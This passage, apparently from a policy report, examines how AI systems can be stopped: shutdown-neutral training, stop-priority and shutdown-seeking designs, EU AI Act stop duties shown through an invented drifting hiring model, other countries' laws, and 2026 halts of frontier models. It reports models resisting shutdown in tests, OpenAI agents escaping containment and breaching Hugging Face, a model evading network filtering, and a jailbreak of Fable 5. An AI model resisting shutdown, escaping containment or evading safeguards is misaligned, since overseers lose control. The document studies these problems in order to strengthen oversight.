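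In the first experiments, simple agents in small grids learned to be both useful and neutral. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to larger neural networks and language models. On new grids, agents trained with the special reward scored 11% or 17% higher on usefulness than ordinary agents, depending on the learning algorithm. According to an update to the paper's online summary, *Towards shutdownable agents*, the team corrected some of the language-model results in October 2026 because the order of the options had influenced the models' choices. The team repeated the experiments with bigger models, put the options in random order and let the models reason before answering. The trained models were again useful and neutral in situations they had not seen in training.

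That measure leaves out the method's main drawback, which is lost reward. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or delay its shutdown and collect two. An ordinary agent delays and gets two, while a neutral agent delays half the time and averages 1.5. The neutral agent still gets a perfect score, because it does as well as possible in each length of run. If the long run offered 100 coins, it would average only 50.5. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax and points out that it has no upper limit. An agent that is supposed to finish long projects could hardly choose at random whether to continue. The experiments show that training can produce the pattern of choices Thornley wants, but because they only involved collecting coins on a grid, they are weak evidence that the pattern would survive in a system with much to gain from staying on.

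### Putting the stop command above everything else

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the stop command absolute priority, which an ordinary reward cannot do. Suppose the designers add a bonus of 100 for obeying, and each task is worth up to 10. A system that could finish eleven tasks at full value by ignoring the command would gain by ignoring it. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. An infinite bonus would make the system useless, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 2, so the system could not tell a good way of doing its task from a bad one.

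One design has the system rank outcomes the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The system first checks whether each option obeys the stop command, and considers the value of the task only if the options tie. No amount of useful work can outweigh the command. When nobody has ordered a stop, the system can still choose the best way to do its job.

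The main weakness is that Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to build this ranking into a real system. Learning it from examples of human choices is unreliable, because the data must show that people want a shutdown only when they have ordered one, whatever the task. The ranking may also make a system behave oddly under uncertainty. If the slightest improvement in the chance of obeying outranks the whole task, the system could spend all its time checking for a stop command. The model avoids this because its system always knows whether someone has ordered a stop. The model also leaves out time, which matters a great deal in Thornley's work.

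Even if a system always obeys the stop command, stopping it is safe only if it ends up in a safe state. Benavoli and colleagues compare the command to switching off an aircraft's autopilot, which is safe because a qualified pilot is there to take over.

### A system that aims to be switched off

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the odder idea, which other researchers had explored before, of making being switched off the system's primary goal. The useful task is a second-best goal, which the system pursues as long as it cannot reach the off switch. The designers run the system in a closed computing environment that is deliberately a little weak. They put this environment inside a second one that is as strong as possible, and place the switch between the two. A system of ordinary ability cannot reach the switch, so it does the useful task, but one that becomes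 dangerously capable breaks out of the inner environment and switches itself off.

For example, the designers could tell the system that visiting a certain public website will shut it down. If it gained unrestricted internet access, it could immediately use that access to reach its primary goal.

Conitzer shows that the scheme would prevent anyone from creating a dangerous system if four strong assumptions hold:

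1. The designers have foreseen every dangerous ability and made sure that a somewhat weaker version of it is enough to reach the switch.
2. Abilities grow gradually, so that people test one of these weaker systems first.
3. That system goes straight to the switch and presses it.
4. People then stop building stronger systems.

The fourth is doubtful because a company could strengthen the inner environment and try again. But the main weakness is the third. People want an off switch in case training gives a system the wrong goals, but this one works only if training has given it the right primary goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes one way this could fail. If the system comes to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake, it may stay on indefinitely to keep taking them. Conitzer presents the scheme as an addition to other safety measures, and it could not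 replace them.

### Keeping the switch out of the system's reach

Benavoli and colleagues note that some recent models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. Thorstad cautions that the most comprehensive study covered a single kind of task with no serious harm at stake, and that other researchers eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by making the instructions clearer. Those tests used models from 2025, so they are weak evidence about whether current models would do the same, but they are still a good reason to design a stop that doesn't rely on the model's cooperation.

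The mathematical model in *Human Control* (2023) separates the system's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, and allows for a command that shuts the system down whatever it decides. All the proposals above try to influence the system's decision. An outside stop does not depend on that decision. Examples include cutting the power, cancelling the system's access to other computers, and an exchange cancelling a trading firm's orders.

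An outside stop works only if the system cannot alter the switch or change who may use it. But the software that trains the system needs a record of every halt. If it treats a forced stop as an ordinary failure, the next version may learn to avoid situations where it gets stopped, like the robot that stays indoors, even if the switch is well protected. Engineers should therefore log who ordered each halt, when it began and which actions it replaced.

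An outside stop has limits too. *Human Control* notes that a system may already have started other programs, which may keep running after the original shuts down. Conitzer points out that a system able to talk to people might persuade them to act for it, and it could presumably talk them out of using the switch. According to Perez, engineers have made real progress on preventing systems from resisting interruption but have no robust solution, which complicates proposed laws that would require a shutdown capability.

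Most of the systems in the earlier cases could not do any of this. Epic's sepsis model, for example, had no means of affecting the committee that switched it off. For such systems, an outside switch and careful records are enough, and the harder problem is knowing when to use the switch. The research on incentives matters most for agents that plan ahead and can change the computers they run on. Their developers also need an outside switch in place before training starts, because an agent can learn from the very first interruption.

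## The stop button in the EU AI Act and the laws of other countries

The EU AI Act requires an outside stop switch for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help employers hire staff or officials decide on welfare benefits. The Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops the system or has someone develop it and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it.

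An invented example shows how the duties fit together. A software company supplies ten retail chains with a model that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. Each chain gets 400 applications a month, half of them from women, and interviews the 30% that the model ranks highest. The company retrains the model every week on data about which new employees stayed for six months. At first, women and men have the same chance of an interview. Then the chains introduce night shifts, and employees who look after children start to leave sooner. The model learns to rank people with gaps in their employment record lower, and these people are more often women. It now picks 27% of the women and 33% of the men.

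### Which duties apply today

If this happened in December 2026, few of the Act's stopping rules would help. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for hiring systems and the other sensitive uses on the Act's list, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The regulation cites the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the changes.

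| Provision | Subject | Does it apply to a hiring system yet? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15(4) | Feedback loops in systems that keep learning | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 43(4) | Changes that the provider planned in advance | Since 2 August 2026, but there is nothing to assess until December 2027 |
| Article 14(4)(e) | The "stop" button | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(5) | The deployer's duty to suspend | From 2 December 2027 |
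| Article 20 | The provider's duty to correct, withdraw, disable or recall | From 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 79 to 83 | The powers of national authorities | Since 2 August 2026, but without the high-risk rules to enforce |
| Article 93 | The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2026, if the system uses such a model |

The odd entries arise because lawmakers postponed only the parts of the Act that define high-risk systems and set out the duties that apply to them, as the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. National authorities therefore already have their powers, but for now they can enforce little besides the Act's prohibitions and transparency rules. An employer whose model discriminates is still accountable under equality and data protection law.

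The same text contains a larger gap. The Act will cover a high-risk system put on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but those meant for private employers have no such deadline. It is unclear whether months of automatic retraining count as such a change. If they do not, the hiring model could drift for years without being covered by the Act, and the company would have a reason never to redesign it. The rest of the example assumes that the company first sold the model in 2028.

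### Noticing the drift

Article 15(4) addresses the cause of the problem by requiring the provider of a system that keeps learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The hiring model has such a loop because the women it ranks low get no interview and never show whether they would have stayed. The company could weaken the loop by asking each chain to interview a few randomly chosen low-ranked applicants, much as the lender in the opening example could have made a few extra loans. The phrase "as far as possible" doesn't specify how many interviews would be enough.

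Article 43(4) also lets a provider plan changes in advance. A provider must have a high-risk system assessed against the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after any substantial modification. Changes to a learning system do not count as substantial if the provider described them in the first assessment. The FDA's change control plans for medical devices work similarly, but the FDA must accept the plan, whereas the provider of a hiring system carries out the assessment itself. Suppose the company describes its weekly retraining and promises that no group's chance of an interview will fall below 80% of another's. Women's chance is now 27/33, or 82%, of men's, so the model has drifted but stayed within its plan.

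Someone also has to notice the drift, which is hard for a single chain because in one month it has figures for only 200 women and 200 men. Even if the model treated them alike, chance would produce a gap of six points or more in about one month out of five. Over three months, chance would produce a gap that wide only about 2% of the time, but by then 18 women at that chain, and 180 across all ten, have missed out on an interview because of the model. The company could have detected the gap in the first month by combining the chains' figures, because among 4,000 applicants chance would produce it less than once in 10,000 months.

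The Act requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, so they should be the first to notice a problem. Applicants are worst placed to notice one, because each knows only their own result.

### What the button stops

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The people the deployer assigns to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", after which the system should halt in a safe state. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". One of the Act's recitals, which Perez quotes, adds that the system must not be able to override its built-in constraints, which matters for agents that might learn to resist a switch.

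A stop button for the hiring model would be easy to build but would achieve little. A recruiter who presses it stops the ranking at one chain, while the model keeps ranking applicants at the other nine and learning from the results. The recruiter's chain is left with a pile of unread applications, and it is in a safe state only if somebody has time to read them. If the recruiters work through the last ranked list instead, the bias continues after the stop.

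Technical standards are meant to turn such general duties into engineering requirements. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one whose reference the EU has officially published, is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, announces the first standard for the Act, which covers providers' quality management systems. The standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Even excellent quality management does not ensure that a company has a good way to stop its product.

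The standard that covers the stop button is still a draft. The public could comment on it until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. The contents list of the German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes reaction times, tests for automation bias, a short clause on the transition to a safe state, and a clause on cases where a person cannot intervene in real time. Cruise's robotaxi, which moved off within two seconds of hitting a pedestrian, was such a case.

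### Suspending at one chain, disabling at all ten

*Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, sets out the deployer's duties. If a chain has "reason to consider" that using the model as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must "without undue delay" suspend use of the model and inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale. The Act takes its definition of a risk from general product law, where the danger must go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. The Act gives no figure for how many months of unequal results are enough to trigger these duties. Perez criticises this kind of trigger because the regulated company judges for itself whether the condition has been met.

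The deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them. That may be too short to trace a slow drift. If the bias began in January and the chain discovers it in September, the chain may already have deleted the records of the first applicants affected. Article 26 also requires the chain to tell applicants that it uses the model, but not to tell rejected applicants that the ranking was faulty.

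Under the European Commission's text of *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the system also presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes, together with the deployer that reported it, and inform the authority. In the Act, withdrawing a system means keeping it from reaching new customers, while recalling it includes switching off copies already in use.

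In the example, a rollback to the version from before the night shifts would last only until the next weekly retraining, so the company would also have to stop the learning until it changed the training method. Article 20 lets the company choose the remedy.

The duty to stop a system can also fall to a firm that cannot stop it. If a chain sells or uses the model under its own name, or modifies it substantially, the chain replaces the software company as the provider of that system. The chain would then have the duty to disable the model, even if it still runs on the software company's servers and only that company could switch it off. The software company owes the chain cooperation and technical access, but Perez points out that the Act directs these duties at assessing the system's conformity, not at stopping it.

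### When the authorities step in

The European Commission's text of *Article 79* requires a national authority to evaluate a system if the authority has sufficient reason to suspect a risk. If it finds a breach, it orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the operator fails to do so, the authority must restrict, withdraw or recall the system itself and notify the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the authority's measure counts as justified.

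In fifteen working days, or three weeks, the hiring model would rank about 1,400 more women at the ten chains, and roughly 42 of them would lose an interview because of it. The evaluation beforehand would take longer, and Article 79 sets no deadline for it.

The authority might also find that the company had done everything the Act required, since the model never left the limits in its plan. Under *Article 82*, if a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers people's safety or fundamental rights, the authority must require the operator to remove the risk, and the European Commission then reviews whether the measure was justified. This is one of the Act's better ideas, because a learning system can cause harm that nobody anticipated when writing its limits. The neighbouring articles cover systems whose provider wrongly classified them as not high-risk, disputes between member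 states, and formal faults such as missing paperwork.

If the company had built its product on a general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chatbots, the European Commission could use Article 93 to require that model's provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026), a European Commission notice, mentions fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover but calls technical discussions with providers the "first tool of choice". Recalling a model because of one hiring product would also disable everything else companies had built on it, so this power suits faults in the model itself.

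The steps do not form a procedure for stopping a system. Perez observes that the Act sets the order in which the parties inform one another but not the order in which they act, and that it does not require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running. No public authority has any power over the stop button in Article 14.

The Act covers restarting in even less detail. A chain that has suspended the model under Article 26 may resume using it when it decides that the risk has passed. It does not have to show the authority new figures first or wait for the provider to finish its investigation. In contrast, California's robotaxi regulator made Cruise prove that it had corrected its faults before its cars could drive again.

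### The recruiter as a safeguard

Article 14 depends on people noticing that the system is wrong, and researchers have long doubted that they can. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green concludes that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. The policies may also do harm by making faulty tools look safe and letting vendors and agencies avoid blame. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review.

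Recent evidence from hiring supports the first part of this. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen job applicants with recommendations from a simulated AI. Participants working alone, or with an unbiased AI, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants favoured the same candidates up to 90% of the time. The candidates had similar qualifications, so participants had little to lose by following the AI, and professional recruiters with a reputation to protect might have resisted more. But in real hiring, too, a biased ranking has the most influence when candidates are similar.

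The Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that awareness is a weak remedy and hard to enforce. The provider has to make people aware, but the bias also comes from the system's design and the deployer's workplace. A recruiter with five minutes for each shortlist will probably follow the system's ranking, however good the training was.

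Defenders of the Act can reply that the overseer is only one of several safeguards. Providers must also manage risks, test for accuracy and monitor their systems after sale. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The draft standard would go beyond awareness of automation bias by including tests for it. Laux and Ruschemeier had asked for something similar when they proposed that standards draw on research into how people work with AI.

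This reply is convincing about the Act as a whole but not about the stop button. Even a perfectly attentive recruiter sees one shortlist at a time, and no single shortlist reveals that the model picks 27% of women and 33% of men. The fault appears only when somebody adds up months of results, as it did in Amsterdam's welfare pilot. The recruiter can catch an absurd ranking, but whoever monitors the totals has to catch a drift, and that person needs the authority to suspend the model. A provider could test how well recruiters catch absurd rankings by planting 100 of them among the real ones and counting how many the recruiters reject. If they reject only 30, they are not a reliable safeguard.

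For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features, the Act requires two people to confirm each match separately. If each reviewer misses half of the false matches and their mistakes are independent, a quarter get past both, but up to half can get through if both reviewers defer to the same score on the screen. The second reviewer therefore helps most when neither can see the other's answer and both look at the pictures before the score.

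### Forty instruments, seven binding stops

Few other laws go even as far as the AI Act. Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, international principles, technical standards and company policies, and found a binding stop requirement in seven. The seven are the AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese measures, Vietnam's AI law, and a Californian law that requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has removed the labelling of AI-generated content. Only the AI Act, Vietnam's law and one of the Korean laws allow anyone to stop a running system. The other four apply to a service or to permission to use it.

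The count slightly understates how far the law provides for stopping AI. Thirteen of the forty are chatbot statutes from twelve American states that address the same problem, and counting them as one would leave seven out of 28. Another nine are technical standards or company frameworks, which do not have the force of law by themselves. Perez also excludes laws about activities that existed before AI, so the count omits the kill function in EU trading law and California's power to take robotaxis off the road, which are among the strongest stopping powers in use. The survey therefore shows that general AI laws rarely provide for stopping, but it does not show that regulators lack this power in every field.

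| Law | What triggers a stop | Who can order or must carry out the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The head of any central government agency can request it |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | A serious incident | Developers and providers must act, and state agencies can require it |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Serious violations, or a refusal to correct them | Regulators can order the service suspended |
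| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | A major security threat, or a refusal to correct violations | The provider must limit or stop the service, and regulators can order it stopped |

Korea's "emergency shutdown" rule, which sounds the strongest, requires a company that receives a shutdown request to comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a way to shut their systems down, so an agency could order a shutdown that the company can't carry out. Perez doubts that a power spread across the central government, with no dedicated body behind it, would work in an emergency. A newer Korean AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to stop a violation, but only after an investigation.

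Article 12 of Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities most clearly. After an incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority, while deployers and users must record and report the incident and help resolve it. State agencies can require suspension, recall or reassessment. Vietnam also treats older systems more sensibly than the EU does. They have 12 months to comply, or 18 in health care, education and finance, but the authority can have them suspended in the meantime if they risk causing serious harm.

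The two Chinese measures mainly control information. Providers of generative AI must stop producing and transmitting illegal content when they find it, and correct the fault through measures such as further training. The 2026 measures, which cover AI that imitates human interaction, also require a provider that stops a service over a security threat to keep the relevant records. Perez found no other instrument in force that covers what to preserve after a stop, although a US bill would require such preservation.

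China also lets individual users turn off personalised recommendations. Under rules that took effect in March 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms must offer this option and stop the recommendations immediately for anyone who uses it. The user needs no evidence or official permission, which makes this the simplest stop in any of these laws. However, it protects only the person who uses it, and the algorithm continues to learn from everyone else. It also works only where people can do without the service. A job applicant who could opt out of the ranking would still need the chain to read the application some other way.

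None of the Asian laws fits the hiring model well. The model threatens nobody's life and generates no content, and a slow drift may never cause anything that counts as a serious incident under Vietnam's law. Of the laws discussed here, only the AI Act was written with such a case in mind, and its rules for such cases do not apply yet.

AI agents create a different gap. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different firms may control them. If the model's provider cuts off access to the model, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received. No instrument in force covers the servers, the processors or the power supply, and none provides for a halt at several places at once.

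### Who pays for a late stop, and for a needless one

A company deciding whether to suspend a system compares costs that fall on different people. Suppose it costs a chain €2,000 to have recruiters read a month's applications themselves, and that a faulty model does €10,000 of harm a month to the women it passes over. If q is the probability that the model is faulty, suspending it is worthwhile for everyone taken together when

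q × €10,000 > €2,000,

which means when q is above 20%. But if the chain expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm, because most of the women will never find out, it saves money by waiting until q is above 80%.

Fines are supposed to close that gap. Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider or deployer that breaks its duties under the AI Act risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Applicants do not receive this money and have to rely on other laws. Under EU equality law, if a woman establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. Those facts are hard to get. The Court of Justice held in *Meister* (2012) that a rejected applicant has no right to know whether the employer hired someone else, although a refusal to disclose anything may count against the employer.

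The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, makes it easier to claim compensation when software injures someone, damages property or destroys data. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that arise while the software is under their control, including defects caused by their updates. The directive would help a patient or pedestrian injured because a manufacturer stopped its system too late, but it does not cover the loss of a job interview. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims about AI.

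Stopping without cause has costs as well. A chain that suspends a sound model loses the €2,000 and perhaps a subscription fee. The software company risks more, because disabling the model everywhere disrupts ten customers, who may sue for breach of contract. Courts may also count a recall against the company that ordered it when they decide whether the product was defective. A company with a small doubt about its system therefore has reasons to keep quiet. If the fault is real, keeping quiet is a poor strategy, because each week adds claims and makes the fine more likely.

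Authorities face a similar risk. They must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before ordering a stop, unless the matter is urgent, and the state may have to pay damages if they get it wrong. In *AGM-COS.MET* (2007), a Finnish official said on television that an Italian company's vehicle lifts were dangerous, although they had the certification EU law required. The Court of Justice held that a state can be liable for such statements. The threat of damages protects companies from careless officials, but it may also make a cautious authority wait for proof that only the company can supply.

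The AI Act does not protect a deployer or provider that stops a system in good faith and turns out to be mistaken, but a contract can. The software company and its customers could agree that either side may suspend the model on specified evidence, such as a six-point gap over two months, without owing the other anything. They would then have to decide what evidence justifies a stop before a dispute arises.

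## Government and company halts of frontier models in 2026

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, to block foreigners' access to two frontier models it had released three days earlier. Anthropic had to switch both off for everyone. The government published neither its evidence nor the standard it had applied. OpenAI paused its own training of frontier models twice in the following months, the second time after an automatic shutdown had failed. The United States has no law on who may halt a frontier model or on what grounds, although a bill introduced in July would create one.

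### How a bar on foreigners became a stop for everyone

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. It therefore gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block risky requests. Perez notes that requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry went to a weaker model instead.

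The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from accessing either model. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Perez cites a news report that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

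The government ordered Anthropic to cut off only foreign nationals, but the company had to cut off everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An account with an American address and payment card may belong to a French student in Boston, for example. It is unclear whether officials expected a complete stop, because they have not published the directive.

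The halt probably did less damage than its scale suggests, because Anthropic's older models kept working and customers had only had three days to build on Fable 5. The same order a year after release could have interrupted thousands of businesses that depended on the model.

### What the government knew, and what Anthropic disputed

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On the day of the order, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company understood that the technique essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

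Anthropic argued that this was a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one kind of behaviour, and that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, which would unlock many kinds. It also suspected that no company could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, every developer would have to stop releasing new models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process "grounded in technical facts".

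Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and all eight models it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the behaviour in the report added little danger, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have drawn out of Fable 5, which has Mythos 5's abilities underneath its safeguards. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of those abilities, but it was testing its own product and had a lot of money at stake.

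The government has published nothing that would let outsiders determine whether the order was justified. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the order is harder to justify, although strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

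The legal basis is just as unclear. Perez points out that an executive order on frontier AI from earlier that month does not specify who may halt a model, and states that it does not authorise mandatory approval before release. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model that June at the government's request, under protest and on the basis of voluntary agreements. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

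### The staged return

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" it, in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

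In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests from programmers than before. A determined user can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Anthropic says the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. Its monitoring might also catch someone who makes a hundred similar requests.

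Perez welcomes the restoration as a rare staged return that depended on evidence. It was more orderly than the return of Michigan's sepsis alerts. But the government never published the test that Fable 5 had to pass, so other developers cannot tell what they would have to show after a similar order. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks, and the new classifier deals with only one.

### OpenAI's two pauses

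In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The breach led OpenAI to halt some of its work and gave Congress a reason to consider a shutdown law. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company first halted research jobs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each one before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

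Other work stayed on hold after the two weeks. OpenAI had not yet begun its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. Many jobs involving Astra, a forthcoming model that the company thought might have critical hacking abilities, were waiting to move to more secure computers. The pause was only partial, since some of Astra's training continued.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had missed some training runs that used tools. Automated detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written down. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

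This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. It suits research because a needless pause delays OpenAI's work and costs it money but doesn't interrupt service to customers.

The new arrangements failed on 20 September, when a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and used it to contact an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown did not work, and staff took about two and a half hours more to end the run manually.

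Knight Capital's staff ignored their warnings in 2012, whereas a staff member at OpenAI acknowledged this alert but may have assumed that the shutdown had worked. Acknowledging an alert should therefore start a second check of whether the run has ended.

OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume them only after validating its fixes and completing further tests in which people try to break the safeguards. It also abandoned the escaped model's training run and planned to start a new one. This was a sensible precaution, because resuming the old run would have kept whatever the model had learned in it.

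During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing it. OpenAI calls a full safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star" for now. OpenAI set the conditions for ending its own pause and judged whether it had met them, whereas Cruise had to satisfy a regulator.

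### A halt within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and customer release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now takes place without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. The same report states that when someone orders a halt, a research job stops producing output within 35 seconds.

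The 35-second limit applies to research jobs and does not guarantee how quickly OpenAI could withdraw ChatGPT. It also starts only when the order is given, and most of the delay may come before then. If the September escape happened again with the same warning times, 18 minutes would pass before anyone acknowledged the alert. If the order followed immediately, the output would end after a total of about 18 minutes and 35 seconds, compared with nearly three hours in September.

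The automatic stop could remove most of that wait, but this kind of mechanism failed in September, so OpenAI needs to test it regularly on real jobs. A model may also have already sent a message or changed a file by the time it stops.

### Where someone can halt an agent

Perez's six halting points for an AI agent differ in who controls them and in what may carry on after a stop.

| Halting point | Who usually controls it | What may continue |
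|---|---|---|
| The model | Its developer | Instructions that the agent's program has already received |
| Tools and passwords | The business using the agent, and the owners of the connected services | The model's output, and any tool that nobody has disconnected |
| The server running the agent's program | That business or its cloud provider | Programs the agent has started elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The developer or a cloud company | Copies of the model on other servers |
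| The chips | The owner of the data centre | Work on other chips |
| The power supply | The data centre and its electricity company | Anything running at another site |

Anthropic's withdrawal in June acted at the first of these points. Businesses can intervene at the level of the tools their agents use. Salesforce's MuleSoft, for example, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the passwords and other credentials the agent needs. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

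The same article describes a 2024 proposal from a Washington think tank for chips that would run only with a valid licence. Withholding the licence could stop a model even if its developer refused to cooperate. But it might also stop unrelated work on the same chips, and cutting the power would affect everyone in the building. Stopping the model itself or its tools is more precise, but depends on the right company acting. A developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot switch off the copies that other people run.

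None of these stops reverses what the agent has already done. A purchasing agent might wrongly place an order every 30 seconds and schedule a program to place more at midnight. If a manager cuts off the model after ten minutes, it places no more orders, but suppliers already have twenty, and the scheduled program will still run. The manager needs a list of everything the agent did, and someone has to cancel the orders one by one. A trading firm's kill function likewise doesn't reverse purchases the firm has already completed.

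A halt may also interrupt an agent halfway through a task, for instance after it has debited one account but before it has credited another. Someone must then finish or reverse the transfer to restore a safe state. Perez wants the law to require a working stop at each point where someone can halt an agent, and to give the authorities emergency power over the companies that run the infrastructure.

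### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update these definitions every year.

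A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

1. Stop the system's inference, which means stopping the trained model from producing output.
2. End users' access to it.
3. Suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk.
4. Shut the system down.

The bill does not explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping its inference. DHS would also have to consider requiring less drastic measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

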